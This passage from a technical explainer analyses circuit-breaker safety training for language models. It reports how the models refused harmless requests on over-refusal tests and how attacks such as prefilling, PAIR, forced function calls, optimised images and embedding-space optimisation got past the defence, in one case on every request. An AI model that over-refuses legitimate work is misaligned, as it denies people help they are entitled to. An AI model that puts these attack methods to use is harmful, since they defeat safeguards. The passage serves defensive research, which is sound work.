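where ReLU is a function that keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose a token in a harmful text has the original state (3, 4). Before training, both versions produce this state, so the cosine similarity is 1 and so is the loss. If training turns the state to (4, 3), the cosine similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The state has turned by 16 degrees, but the loss has hardly fallen. At (−4, 3) the cosine similarity is (−12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0, and the push stops.

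The retain loss is the Euclidean distance between the two versions' states on ordinary text:

L_retain = ‖h_trained − h_original‖

RMU squares this distance and circuit breakers do not, which matters most for small shifts. If an ordinary state moves by 0.1, RMU's loss is 0.01 and the circuit breaker loss is 0.1. Circuit breaker training therefore still penalizes shifts that RMU barely penalizes.

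### Why the push stops at a right angle

Without the ReLU, training could lower the loss further by turning the state past the right angle, all the way to (−3, −4), where the cosine similarity is −1. Zou and colleagues added the ReLU to prevent this, because a reversed state would be a poor defence: it carries the same information as the original with the sign flipped. With the ReLU, a token also adds nothing to the loss once its state reaches a right angle, so later updates can go towards the remaining harmful tokens and the ordinary text.

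The training doesn't specify which orthogonal direction a hidden state should take. In two dimensions, only two directions are orthogonal to (3, 4), but Llama 3's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so the directions orthogonal to any one state span 4,095 dimensions. The loss is zero for all of them. It also doesn't depend on the state's length, so (−4, 3) and (−40, 30) have the same loss.

Training can also turn a state at a right angle to its original direction without removing the information in it. Suppose training turned every harmful state by 90 degrees, so that (3, 4) became (−4, 3) and (6, 8) became (−8, 6). The loss would be zero for every token, but turning the states back would recover them exactly. The states would be useless only because the later layers work with the old arrangement. In the Llama-3 version, the adapters cover layers 0 to 20 of 32, so the last 11 layers keep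 their original weights and never learn to use rerouted states. Rerouting therefore gives less protection than removing the information, which Rosati and colleagues hoped to do with noise. An attacker who can retrain the model may be able to exploit the information that remains.

### How the weights change during training

The balance between the two losses shifts as training goes on. At step t of T, the weights are

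c_reroute = α · (1 − t/2T)

c_retain = α · t/2T

For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues used α = 10 and 150 steps. The last column below shows what the total loss would be if the rerouting loss stayed at 0.96 and the retain loss at 0.5.

| Step | Rerouting weight | Retain weight | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 9.6 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 8.45 |
| 150 | 5 | 5 | 7.3 |

Starting with almost no weight on ordinary text is reasonable, because the two versions of the model still agree on it then and there is no damage to repair. The equal weights at the end do not give the two losses equal influence, because the rerouting loss cannot exceed 1, while the loss on ordinary text is a distance between two vectors of 4,096 numbers and can be much larger.

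The paper's appendix gives the other settings. For Mistral-7B, the second model in the main experiments, α was 5. Both models trained on batches of 16, so they saw at most 2,400 examples from each set. The losses apply at layers 10 and 20, and all the weight matrices in layers 0 to 20 have adapters. Training took 20 minutes on one A100, a common data-centre chip. Zou and colleagues found adapters more stable than changing the weights directly, and better at preserving ordinary behaviour. Two later replications used adapters of rank 16. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of that rank has about 131,000 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the number in the full matrix.

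### Harmful answers without their requests

According to Zou and colleagues, the result depends largely on how precisely the training texts produce the hidden states the developer wants to change. To build the harmful set, they had a language model without safety training write short harmful requests and answers in a wide range of categories. They then used BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences, to remove any example too similar to a HarmBench test behaviour. This filter only catches similar wording, so a training example and a test behaviour can still cover the same subject in different words.

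Models with good refusal training, such as Llama-3, need additional training examples. When Llama-3 reads a harmful request followed by a compliant answer, the request alone may put it in a refusing state. Its hidden states on the answer would then differ from those of a jailbroken model, and training would scramble the wrong ones. Zou and colleagues therefore added harmful answers with the user's request removed, so that the model had no request to refuse. These examples lowered the average attack success rate over six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%, while the score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, barely changed (8.1 and 8.0).

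When a harmful example includes the request, the rerouting loss covers the request's tokens as well as the answer's, unlike in RepNoise. Zou and colleagues instead protect refusals by including examples of them in Llama-3's retain set. The two sets may conflict. A token's hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the states on a request are the same whether a refusal or a harmful answer follows. If the retain loss also covers requests, it keeps those states close to the originals while the rerouting loss pushes them away.

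The measurements are consistent with such a conflict. Without refusals in the retain set, the average attack success rate was 0.6%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 8.0 to 7.7. Zou and colleagues preferred the version with refusals, which gives up some robustness for better conversation. A developer who cared more about misuse might reasonably choose the version without them. Zou and colleagues made neither change for Mistral-7B because they considered it to have no refusal training to work around or protect.

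The retain set includes UltraChat, a collection of general conversations in which a model follows instructions, to preserve the hidden states for everyday use. It also includes XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, to stop rerouting from spreading to any text that merely mentions a weapon or a crime. The full XSTest set also has 200 unsafe prompts, according to *Safety for Whom?* (2026).

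A model that has trained on XSTest may do well on it and still refuse other harmless requests. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, which introduces a rival method. On XSTest, the Llama-3 model that Zou and colleagues released scored 85.8%, about the same as the original model's 85.1%. But on harmless prompts that look suspicious, taken from a collection called WildJailbreak, it complied with only 52.4%, compared with 92.0% for the original. Yousefpour and colleagues also trained their own circuit breaker model, using data that included WildJailbreak, and it complied with 89.2%. So the loss does not inevitably cause over-refusal, but the retain set has to contain the kind of harmless prompts the model should still answer. The 89.2% is somewhat inflated because the training and test prompts came from the same collection.

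The choice of harmful training data also matters. Zou and colleagues split their harmful set into six categories, trained a separate Llama-3 model on each, and attacked every model with requests from all six. Each model resisted attacks best in the category it was trained on. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities generalized better to the other categories than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. The choice of category made less difference on Mistral-7B. These results qualify the argument that a developer only needs to cover harmful outputs, because there are many kinds and a developer can easily miss some.

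### Images and tool calls

The same objective works for other kinds of input if the developer builds suitable data. For LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, Zou and colleagues had a model describe ordinary photographs in detail. A language model without safety training then wrote harmful requests and answers based on the descriptions. The researchers alternated between these examples and text during training. They froze the image-processing part of the model and applied the loss only at layer 16, to all tokens after the image.

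Zou and colleagues also made a version for agents, models that act by calling software functions, such as one that sends an email. They took functions from a public dataset, had a language model write harmful requests for them, and had GPT-3.5-turbo produce the corresponding calls. The dataset's original, harmless examples served as the retain set, and the loss was unchanged. They suggest that developers could use the method against power-seeking or dishonesty by changing only the harmful set. That would be harder than it sounds, because the new texts would have to produce the hidden states behind dishonesty, and a lie can look just like an honest mistake.

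### Other targets for harmful states

Rerouting was one of several losses that Zou and colleagues tried. They began with RMU's loss but found that the length of its target needed extensive tuning. They also tried two variants that draw a new random target at every step and rescale vectors to length 1, so that the loss compares only their directions. The target's entries are all positive in one variant and centred on zero in the other.

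The table combines the results from the paper with the Mistral figures from Zou and colleagues' web page. The attack success rates are averages over six attacks. Before this training, Llama-3 scored 8.05 on MT-Bench and Mistral-7B scored 7.60.

| Loss | Llama-3: attack success | Llama-3: MT-Bench | Mistral-7B: attack success | Mistral-7B: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | 2.5% | 8.0 | 7.0% | 7.5 |
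| RMU | did not converge | – | 2.8% | 7.1 |
| New positive target each step | 9.7% | 8.0 | 6.1% | 7.4 |
| New zero-centred target each step | did not converge | – | not reported | – |

Rerouting was clearly the best loss for Llama-3. The choice is less clear for Mistral-7B, where RMU's loss allowed less than half as many successful attacks as rerouting but harmed conversational ability more. The paper calls rerouting the most effective loss for balancing robustness and capability. The Mistral results support that claim, but they don't show that rerouting is the most robust loss.

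The failure of RMU's loss to converge on Llama-3 may also be weak evidence about RMU itself. One passage in the paper describes the target as a random direction with a large length, as in the original method, but the passage on this experiment calls it a unit vector, which has length 1. If the second description is right, the experiment left out the large length that Li and colleagues had found to be essential. Yousefpour and colleagues did train Llama-3 with RMU. It resisted attacks almost as well as their circuit breaker model, with an average attack success rate of 10.8% compared with 8.6%, but its average score on eight capability tests fell from 67.1 to 54.8, while the circuit breaker model scored 66.6. Their comparison is more informative than a run that never converged, and its results also favour rerouting.

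Zero-centred targets probably failed on Llama-3 because they are nearly orthogonal to one another, so each step pulls the states in a new direction and the pulls cancel out. A state's distance from the next target is about √2, or 1.41, whatever the state's direction, so the loss cannot fall. Positive targets, like RMU's, all point in similar directions. If their entries are evenly spread between 0 and 1, a state that points along their average has a cosine similarity of about 0.87 with each new target, which gives a distance of √(2 − 2 × 0.87), or about 0.5. Training can therefore reduce this loss a lot by drawing all harmful states towards one direction, much as RMU does.

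Zou and colleagues mention two targets that are more meaningful but leave them to future work. One is a direction associated with refusal. The other is the embedding of the token that ends a text, which might make the model stop instead of producing nonsense.

### Using the recipe on other models

Researchers who retrained circuit breakers for their own comparisons often had to change the settings. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used 500 steps because preliminary experiments showed its models needed longer training than the original paper reported. *HARC* (2026) found that the Llama recipe was too weak for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The loss stopped falling early, and attacks still worked fairly well. *HARC* therefore used 500 steps with batches of 64 and raised α to 32. This took about 13 times as many training examples as the original recipe.

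The extra examples probably helped more than the larger α. Because α multiplies both weights, it scales the total loss without changing the balance between its parts. The optimiser used in *HARC* largely cancels out this scaling.

Yunis, Huo and colleagues nevertheless report in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024) that α and the choice of layers both made a large difference. They used circuit breakers to make a model decline anything outside its assigned task, such as a recipe request to a tool that classifies film reviews. When they had only a few kinds of off-topic request to train on, the method worked well and carried over to new kinds better than ordinary fine-tuning did, but ordinary fine-tuning was better when the examples were more varied.

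They also found circuit breakers much harder to tune, since a small change in the number of steps could make performance "fluctuate wildly". Larger training sets caused problems too, perhaps because it is hard to make so many different states orthogonal at once. Although off-topic requests differ from harmful ones, the loss is the same, so developers should expect to search for new settings for each model. Attack results for a retrained circuit breaker model therefore depend partly on how thorough that search was.

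### Inside the trained model

Zou and colleagues gave the original and trained models the same prefilled opening of a harmful answer and compared their hidden states token by token. In Llama-3, the states stayed similar at layer 5, below the layers where the loss applies. From layer 10 onwards, their cosine similarity dropped sharply while the model was still processing the prefilled words. The state vectors often became much longer too, although the loss does not reward length.

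The extra length probably comes from the way a transformer builds its states. Each step adds a vector to the running total, so the easiest way to change the total's direction may be to add a large vector. Adding (−4, 3), an orthogonal vector of the same length, to the earlier state (3, 4) gives (−1, 7), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the original. Adding (−40, 30) instead gives (−37, 34) and lowers the similarity to 0.10. The original (3, 4) is still part of the sum, but when the next step rescales the state to a standard length, that part shrinks to about a tenth of its former size. Circuit breakers may therefore work partly as RMU does, by making states too long for later layers to use. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* describes the effect as catapulting the states away from the region that normal text occupies.

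One of the Mistral-7B examples fits this explanation well. The prefilled opening disguised the name of a drug with hyphens, and this time the states did not change until the model had begun to generate text. Even then the cosine similarity, which the loss measures, fell only slightly, while the states in later layers became much longer. The model still broke down. The example also suggests that rerouting depends on the model recognising what a text is about, and that the disguised word delayed this. Zou and colleagues show only a few such prompts, all with prefilled answers, so it is hard to tell how typical either pattern is.

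*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, by Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), plots the models' states in two dimensions for a much larger sample of texts, 2,400 each from the harmful set and the retain set. The two kinds of text overlapped heavily in the original Llama-3 but formed clearly separate clusters in the circuit breaker model. The original model's plot uses its last layer and the trained model's uses layer 20, which could explain part of the contrast.

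Bullwinkel and colleagues say they expected this separation because the training represents the two datasets in orthogonal directions. But the loss compares each harmful state only with its own original, never with the states on ordinary text, so the separation is a side effect. The two kinds of text were also already distinguishable in the original model's hidden states. A small classifier reading those states identified harmful tokens with 99.7% accuracy, compared with 99.9% for the circuit breaker model. Training seems to have enlarged this existing difference enough to disrupt the model's output.

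Yunis and colleagues compared circuit breakers with two methods that train on a model's output: ordinary fine-tuning and a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Circuit breakers changed the hidden states throughout the prompt, while the other two methods changed them only near the end, just before the answer starts. They think this makes circuit breakers harder to circumvent. However, circuit breakers changed the states much less on kinds of request that were missing from the training data. A jailbreak that makes a harmful request look unfamiliar could exploit this.

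### What the user sees

The Llama-3 version will usually still give an ordinary refusal to a plain harmful request, because the retain set preserves refusals. Zou and colleagues report that when an attack gets past the refusal, the model commonly starts on a harmful answer and then switches to meaningless text before it reveals anything useful. It is unlikely to recover, because each nonsense token becomes part of the input for the next.

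The line between the two outcomes isn't sharp. The replies to direct harmful requests that Bullwinkel and colleagues collected include both a plain refusal and nonsense. Gibberish also makes refusals harder to count, because it contains no phrase like "I cannot". To measure refusals of harmless requests, Zou and colleagues searched for such phrases and also used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is.

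Nonsense is as useless to an attacker as a refusal, but it is worse for someone whose harmless question triggers the rerouting, because a refusal at least makes clear that the model has declined. Zou and colleagues suggest that a provider could use a probe to detect when the circuit breakers activate, stop the output and show a message that the system considers the request harmful. People who run the open-weight version themselves would see the nonsense unless they added such a detector.

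## What the circuit breaker tests found

Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers into two open chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and attacked both with harmful requests from HarmBench. Before this training, and without any jailbreak, Mistral-7B complied with 57.8% of the requests and Llama-3, which has much stronger refusal training, with 12.4%. For comparison, the researchers also attacked R2D2, a Mistral-7B model that Mazeika and colleagues had adversarially trained against the GCG attack. HarmBench's judge scored the answers.

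### Nine attacks on text

Besides plain requests, the tests covered nine attacks. Several use readable prompts. These include handwritten jailbreaks, translations into six languages, and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording a request until the target complies. The nine also included GCG and prefilling. Of the two attacks with the deepest access, one sets the input embeddings directly and the other pushes hidden states along a direction linked to refusal.

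The table gives attack success rates in percent, followed by two capability scores. "CB" stands for circuit breakers. The last row is the average score on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU.

| | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B + CB | R2D2 | Llama-3 | Llama-3 + CB | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 4.9 | 16.5 | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 23.3 | 59.9 | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
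| GCG | 88.7 | 11.2 | 7.8 | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 4.9 | 46.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten conditions | 76.7 | 9.8 | 31.7 | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.60 | 7.53 | 6.00 | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.21 |
| Six capability tests | 65.4 | 65.4 | 61.2 | 68.8 | 68.3 | 71.9 |

Circuit breakers cut average attack success by 87% on Mistral-7B and 90% on Llama-3. The prefilling result is the best evidence for the idea behind the method. Prefilling skips the point at which a model would normally refuse, so a defence that only made refusals more likely should have done little to stop it. Yet the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama-3 fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Zou and colleagues used generic openings that restate the request, and they note that an opening tailored to the request can work better.

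R2D2 did slightly better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack it was trained against. It also did better on translated requests, mostly because of those in Thai, which succeeded 1.7% of the time against R2D2 and 12.8% against Mistral-7B with circuit breakers. It did far worse against PAIR and prefilling. Training a model against one attack evidently protected it poorly against others.

The comparison of capabilities is less controlled, because R2D2 differs from the chat model in more than its adversarial training. It had only supervised fine-tuning, which may explain some of its low MT-Bench score. Most of its deficit on the six capability tests comes from TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On MMLU it scored 61.3, higher than the original Mistral-7B's 59.1.

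Averages over attacks also make a defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. PAIR, which only requires sending text to the model, still succeeded on 23.3% of requests to Mistral-7B with circuit breakers. On Llama-3, the most effective attack was on input embeddings, which succeeded on 9.6% of requests (15.7% on Mistral-7B). Other researchers soon achieved a much higher success rate with this kind of attack.

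The attacks that Zou and colleagues describe as unseen were absent from the training data, which contained no jailbreak prompts, but the team chose the training settings using attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set. They also limit their claims to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and gets one answer. None of the nine attacks builds up to a harmful request over several messages, as people can easily do in a chat window. The earlier experiment with separate harm categories suggests another limit, since protection was strongest in whichever category the harmful set covered.

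The average capability scores support the claim that the models lost less than 1%, but scores on individual tests changed more. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, Mistral-7B lost 2.2 points and Llama-3 lost 1.8. Mistral-7B gained 1.2 points on school mathematics. These changes are small for a 20-minute training run.

### Cygnet

The last column of the table shows results for Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other methods for controlling hidden states. Only the embedding attack worked on it, with a success rate of 7.9%. Zou and colleagues describe the reduction in harmful output as roughly two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100, but the averages in the table give a factor of about 48.

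Cygnet also outscored the original Llama-3 on both capability measures, which is surprising for a safety method. A good part of the gain came from TruthfulQA, where the score rose from 51.7 to 60.0. But the paper doesn't identify the other methods used in Cygnet or test them separately, so its results can't be credited to circuit breakers. The paper also doesn't give Cygnet's refusal rate on harmless requests, so one can't tell how much of its 0% score on nearly every attack came from being hard to attack and how much from being quick to refuse.

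### Images and function calls

For the image tests, Zou and colleagues gave LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B 133 requests that each refer to a picture, and judged the answers by hand. They chose the most clearly harmful requests from HarmBench and another public benchmark. The attack uses the model's weights to alter the pixels of a picture slightly until the model is likely to start its answer by agreeing. The researchers also tried a simple alternative to circuit breakers, a safety prompt that instructs the model to refuse unsafe questions.

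| Harmful requests answered (%) | Original | Safety prompt | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 77.4 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| Optimised image | 91.0 | 96.2 | 14.3 |

The safety prompt worked well without an attack but gave no protection under one. Circuit breakers reduced compliance with harmful requests accompanied by optimised images by 84%, while scores on two tests of image understanding stayed within half a point of the original. The model still complied with 19 of 133 requests (14.3%), so the paper's claim that the system can "reliably" withstand such images is too strong. Under attack, the model with circuit breakers complied with 22.9% of requests about illegal activity and none involving hate speech.

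This attack also favours the defence because it aims only for an agreeable opening. A model with circuit breakers can produce that opening and still break down a sentence later. An attack that also optimised for the rest of the answer would be a harder test.

The agent tests used 100 requests for Llama-3-8B to take harmful actions by calling software functions. The requests covered cybercrime, disinformation, fraud and harassment. In one, the model has an email function and the user asks it to convince a woman that she has won a $10 million lottery. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results because HarmBench's judge had no training on function calls.

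When the model could choose whether to make a function call, circuit breakers lowered compliance from 58% to 8%. When the researchers forced the answer to begin with a function name, circuit breakers lowered compliance from 82% to 14%, while a safety prompt lowered it only to 78%. Forcing a call this way works much like prefilling, and major providers offer the option to their customers. The paper reports reductions of 84% and 83%, although the first works out to 86% from the raw rates. With only 100 requests, a measured rate of 14% is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 22%.

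The model's score on a public test of ordinary function calling rose from 74.8 to 76.0. The agent results are therefore as good as those for text, but the researchers tried only one attack on agents, the forced call. They did not test, for example, instructions hidden in a web page or email that an agent might read while working.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A company that offers a model to customers will care at least as much about how it handles harmless requests. Zou and colleagues claim to protect models "without compromising model capability", but capability tests consist mostly of school and trivia questions, which rarely sound dangerous. The researchers therefore separately counted refusals on 500 non-toxic English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

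Llama-3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, or from 11 requests to 31. Mistral-7B's rose from 2.0% to 3.4%, while R2D2 refused 10.6%. The paper plays down the increase by noting that Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model from Anthropic, refused 20.6%.

Shortly after Zou and colleagues published their models, the research group Confirm Labs ran the Llama-3 version on OR-Bench and found a much larger effect, with refusals rising from 4% to 38.5%. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this test of over-refusal and used it on 32 models. The test contains about 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but are not, including about 1,000 hard ones that models refuse particularly often.

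Confirm Labs used the full OR-Bench collection, and the circuit breaker model refused more than a third of it. This is more striking because most models rarely refuse prompts from the full collection. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs from an Unveiling Perspective of Safety* (2025) plots the hidden states of two models on OR-Bench prompts. The states for the full collection lie close to those for plainly harmless text, while the states for the hard subset lie closer to those for harmful text.

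To find out why the two tests disagreed, Confirm Labs ran five models on both, using 200 WildChat requests.

| Refusals (%) | WildChat | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Llama-3 + circuit breakers | 9 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The WildChat figures are close to those of Zou and colleagues, so neither side seems to have made a mistake, but the tests measure different things. Confirm Labs read the WildChat requests that at least one model had refused and found that most had nothing to do with danger. Claude declined to write stories about copyrighted characters, or asked for clarification, and the automatic judge sometimes counted a proper answer as a refusal. Comparing the circuit breaker model with Claude on WildChat is therefore weak evidence of how either handles requests that merely sound harmful. Still,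 some of the new refusals on WildChat were like those on OR-Bench. When asked for websites with free ebooks, the original Llama-3 suggested Project Gutenberg, while the circuit breaker model refused.

### Does the model react to words?

Confirm Labs suspected that training had made the model respond to alarming words instead of to what the user wanted. Adding a phrase such as "without breaking the law" to a harmless request often caused a refusal. The model refused to help someone who had Covid, could barely breathe and wanted treatment without breaking the law. It also refused when a user said that a neighbour was a drug dealer who liked guns and explosives, though the user had asked for nothing.

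Another researcher replied that words can't be the whole explanation. The model correctly refused a question about how to put one's boss "to sleep forever", which contains no alarming word, and it refused harmful requests in French. In the translation tests, attacks on Llama-3 succeeded between 2.9% and 5.0% of the time in all six languages, which could not have happened if the model only detected English keywords.

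Later work on hidden states suggests an explanation that fits both sets of examples. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on the hidden states of three chat models to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones. The classifiers labelled most of a set of 100 OR-Bench prompts as harmful. When the researchers converted Llama-3's intermediate states into words, OR-Bench prompts produced a mixture of "sure" and "unfortunately". These models had no circuit breakers, so the overlap existed before any rerouting. If training then pushes the harmful states away from their original positions, it will tend to push nearby harmless states too.

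One weakness of this evidence is that the ordinary prompts were everyday instructions that the researchers had screened to remove anything a model might refuse. A classifier could separate these from harmful prompts just by detecting alarming subjects, and would then misclassify OR-Bench prompts regardless of what else the hidden states contained. But *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar overlap after circuit breaker training. Its plots of Llama-3's hidden states at layer 10 show some harmless but sensitive texts mixed in with harmful ones. One of the paper's examples of a sensitive text is a question about what meth does to the body. Bullwinkel and colleagues had found clearly separate clusters, but they plotted texts from the two training sets, which the model had learned to treat differently.

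### When a stricter line looks like robustness

One reader of the Confirm Labs results questioned whether the refusals were a flaw, since few people would ask for help installing Python "without unauthorized access" and a developer might be happy to turn away anyone who did. That is a fair point about some of the odder OR-Bench prompts, but a poor defence of refusing the Covid patient or a worried parent's questions about drugs.

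Confirm Labs responded by distinguishing between deciding which requests a model should answer and making it hard to trick the model into answering the others. A safety method can improve its score on the second task simply by making the model refuse more requests.

Suppose a model gives every request an alarm score from 0 to 10 and refuses anything above 7. It refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and 5 of 100 harmless ones that sound harmful. If the developer lowers the limit to 5, the model might refuse 95 of the harmful requests and 40 of the harmless ones. The attack success rate would fall from 20% to 5%, but the model would be no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

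*HARC*, which compares several safety methods on Qwen-2.5-7B, reports an extreme case. With its version of the method by Yousefpour and colleagues, only 1.9% of attacks succeeded, but the model also refused every harmless prompt in both over-refusal tests. Its MMLU score barely changed, from 76.4% to 76.3%, so someone checking only attack success and general knowledge would have missed the over-refusal.

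Circuit breakers are not nearly that bad, and a stricter threshold for refusing probably explains only part of their success. For example, refusing more plain requests would not by itself stop a model from continuing a prefilled answer. But rerouting can also disrupt harmless text that resembles the harmful set. The fairest test would set two defences to refuse equally many harmless prompts and then compare their attack success rates. Zou and colleagues did this when they compared circuit breakers with probes, but not in their main experiments. Confirm Labs still considered the method a major step forward.

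### Later measurements

Other researchers have since trained their own circuit breaker models and measured refusals and attack success. The attacks differ between studies, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Study | Model | Harmless prompts | Refusals (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, original training data | OR-Bench | 8.0 → 14.3 | 58.5 → 36.5 |
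| Lu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, multi-turn data added | OR-Bench | 8.0 → 36.0 | 58.5 → 16.5 |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | OR-Bench, hard subset | 65.2 → 74.2 | 13.7 → 7.5 |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Mistral-7B | OR-Bench, hard subset | 14.5 → 52.4 | 46.1 → 9.3 |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | OR-Bench, hard subset | 18.8 → 19.0 | 18.1 → 16.9 |
| *HARC* | Llama-3.1-8B | XSTest | 10.9 → 11.3 | 43.0 → 12.0 |
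| *HARC* | Qwen-2.5-7B | XSTest | 9.1 → 5.7 | 63.2 → 50.9 |

The first five rows show a trade-off. Where circuit breakers stopped many more attacks, they also caused many more refusals. On Qwen2.5-7B, they had little effect on either. Lu and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they tested Llama-3 every 100 steps during a single training run. Attack success kept falling while refusals kept rising. Adding harmful answers obtained through multi-turn attacks to the harmful set made the model much more resistant to such attacks, but it also raised refusals to more than a third of the OR-Bench prompts.

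*HARC*, from July 2026, is the main evidence that circuit breakers don't always cause over-refusal. Its circuit breaker version of Llama-3.1 let through less than a third as many attacks as the original model, and its XSTest result barely changed. The XSTest result is weak evidence if *HARC* reused the retain set of Zou and colleagues, which included that test. But refusals fell on a second test, CoCoNot, from 7.4% to 5.4%. Neither test is as demanding as the hard subset of OR-Bench.

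Refusal rates from different studies are hard to compare even when the test has the same name. The original Llama-3 refused 4% of the prompts in Confirm Labs' sample of OR-Bench and 65.2% of the hard subset. Scoring also affects the results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page, which covers a small public sample, counts refusals by searching for stock phrases, which would miss gibberish. Such differences may explain why Lu and colleagues measured a rise of only 6 points with the original training data, while Confirm Labs measured a rise of more than 34 points on the model that Zou and colleagues released. Retraining may also have produced a milder model.

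The most direct remedy for refusals of harmless prompts is to put more harmless but alarming texts in the retain set. Lu and colleagues added up to 500 OR-Bench prompts with helpful answers, which lowered their Llama-3 model's refusals on other OR-Bench prompts from 36.0% to 11.7% without weakening it against multi-turn attacks. Refusals on XSTest, whose prompts are handwritten, fell less, from 23.6% to 14.0%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the remedy worked well on OR-Bench, but refusals hardly changed on XSTest and rose slightly on another handwritten test. The harmless texts in the retain set apparently need to resemble what real users write, but a language model had generated most of those used here.

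## Attacks on the text embeddings, from July 2024

When Zou and colleagues tested Llama-3 with circuit breakers, the most successful attack was the one on input embeddings, which worked on only 9.6% of requests. The next month, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reported 100% success with a modified version of the same attack. This is a serious correction to the original claim, though the attack requires the model's weights and also reached 100% on models without circuit breakers.

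### Moving through embedding space

Typed text can reach only as many points in the embedding space as there are tokens, but someone who runs the model themselves can feed the first layer any vectors they like. An embedding-space attack uses this freedom to get the model to begin its answer in a particular way. The attacker keeps the harmful request, adds a few extra vectors after it and chooses an opening in which the model agrees to help. They then search for the vectors that make this opening most likely. If e stands for the embedded request, v for the added vectors and y for the opening, the attack minimizes

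L(v) = −ln p(y | e, v)

The probability of the opening is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose it has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The product is 0.01 and the loss is 4.6. If the attacker finds vectors that raise all three probabilities to 0.9, the product is 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.3.

To find such vectors, the attacker computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each number in v rose slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient for all the numbers, of which there are 40,960 in ten added vectors for Llama 3. The attacker then moves each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

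This doesn't work with real tokens, because there is nothing between one token and another. Suppose embeddings were single numbers, the vocabulary had three tokens at 1, 4 and 9, and the loss were (x − 6)². At 1 the gradient is −10, so raising x lowers the loss. An attacker with access to the embeddings can move x to 6, where the loss is 0, but one who types text can do no better than the token at 4, where the loss is 4. GCG, the attack that searches for real tokens, therefore uses the gradient only to suggest promising replacements, then runs the model on them to see which ones lower the loss.

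Vectors can also carry far more information than tokens. Choosing one token out of 128,000 conveys about 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, although a model is unlikely to use them all.

### Results on aligned and unlearned models

Zou and colleagues took the idea of attacking embeddings from earlier work on open-weight models. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) attacked several safety-trained models with requests from HarmBench, without limiting how far the embedding vectors could move. They checked the output at 20 points during each attack and counted the attack as successful if any of the 20 answers was harmful. By this measure, it succeeded on every request to every model, including Llama-3-70B and, in the version presented at NeurIPS in late 2024, both circuit breaker models. The attack averaged one to two seconds per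 request, while attacks on real text took at least three and a half minutes. They allowed ten times as many steps on the circuit breaker models as on the others, but the average time was about the same.

An attacker doesn't have to repeat the search for each request. Schwinn and colleagues also optimised a single set of vectors on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. This universal attack succeeded on 97.5% of the new requests to Mistral-7B with circuit breakers, 96.25% of those to Llama-3 with circuit breakers, and 91.6% of those to Llama 2, an ordinary safety-trained model.

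The attack was also meant to test unlearning. Other researchers had trained a version of Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books, and Schwinn and colleagues asked it 55 questions about them. The original model answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned one 3.6%. With a universal set of added vectors, the unlearned model answered 30.9% correctly. The attack's target opening never contained the answer, so the answers must have come from the model.

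However, the 30.9% counts a question as answered if any of 20 attempts was right, while the original model had one attempt. Schwinn and colleagues also drew 100 varied answers to each question without attacking the embeddings, and at least one was right for 27.8% of the questions. So asking repeatedly was enough to recover most of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

The results were similar on TOFU, a set of facts about fictional authors that researchers teach a model and then make it unlearn. The attack raised the word overlap with the correct answers from 0.28 or less to at least 0.49. None of these unlearned models had corrupted hidden states, so the experiments are better evidence about unlearning in general than about RMU or RepNoise.

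### From 9.6% to 100%

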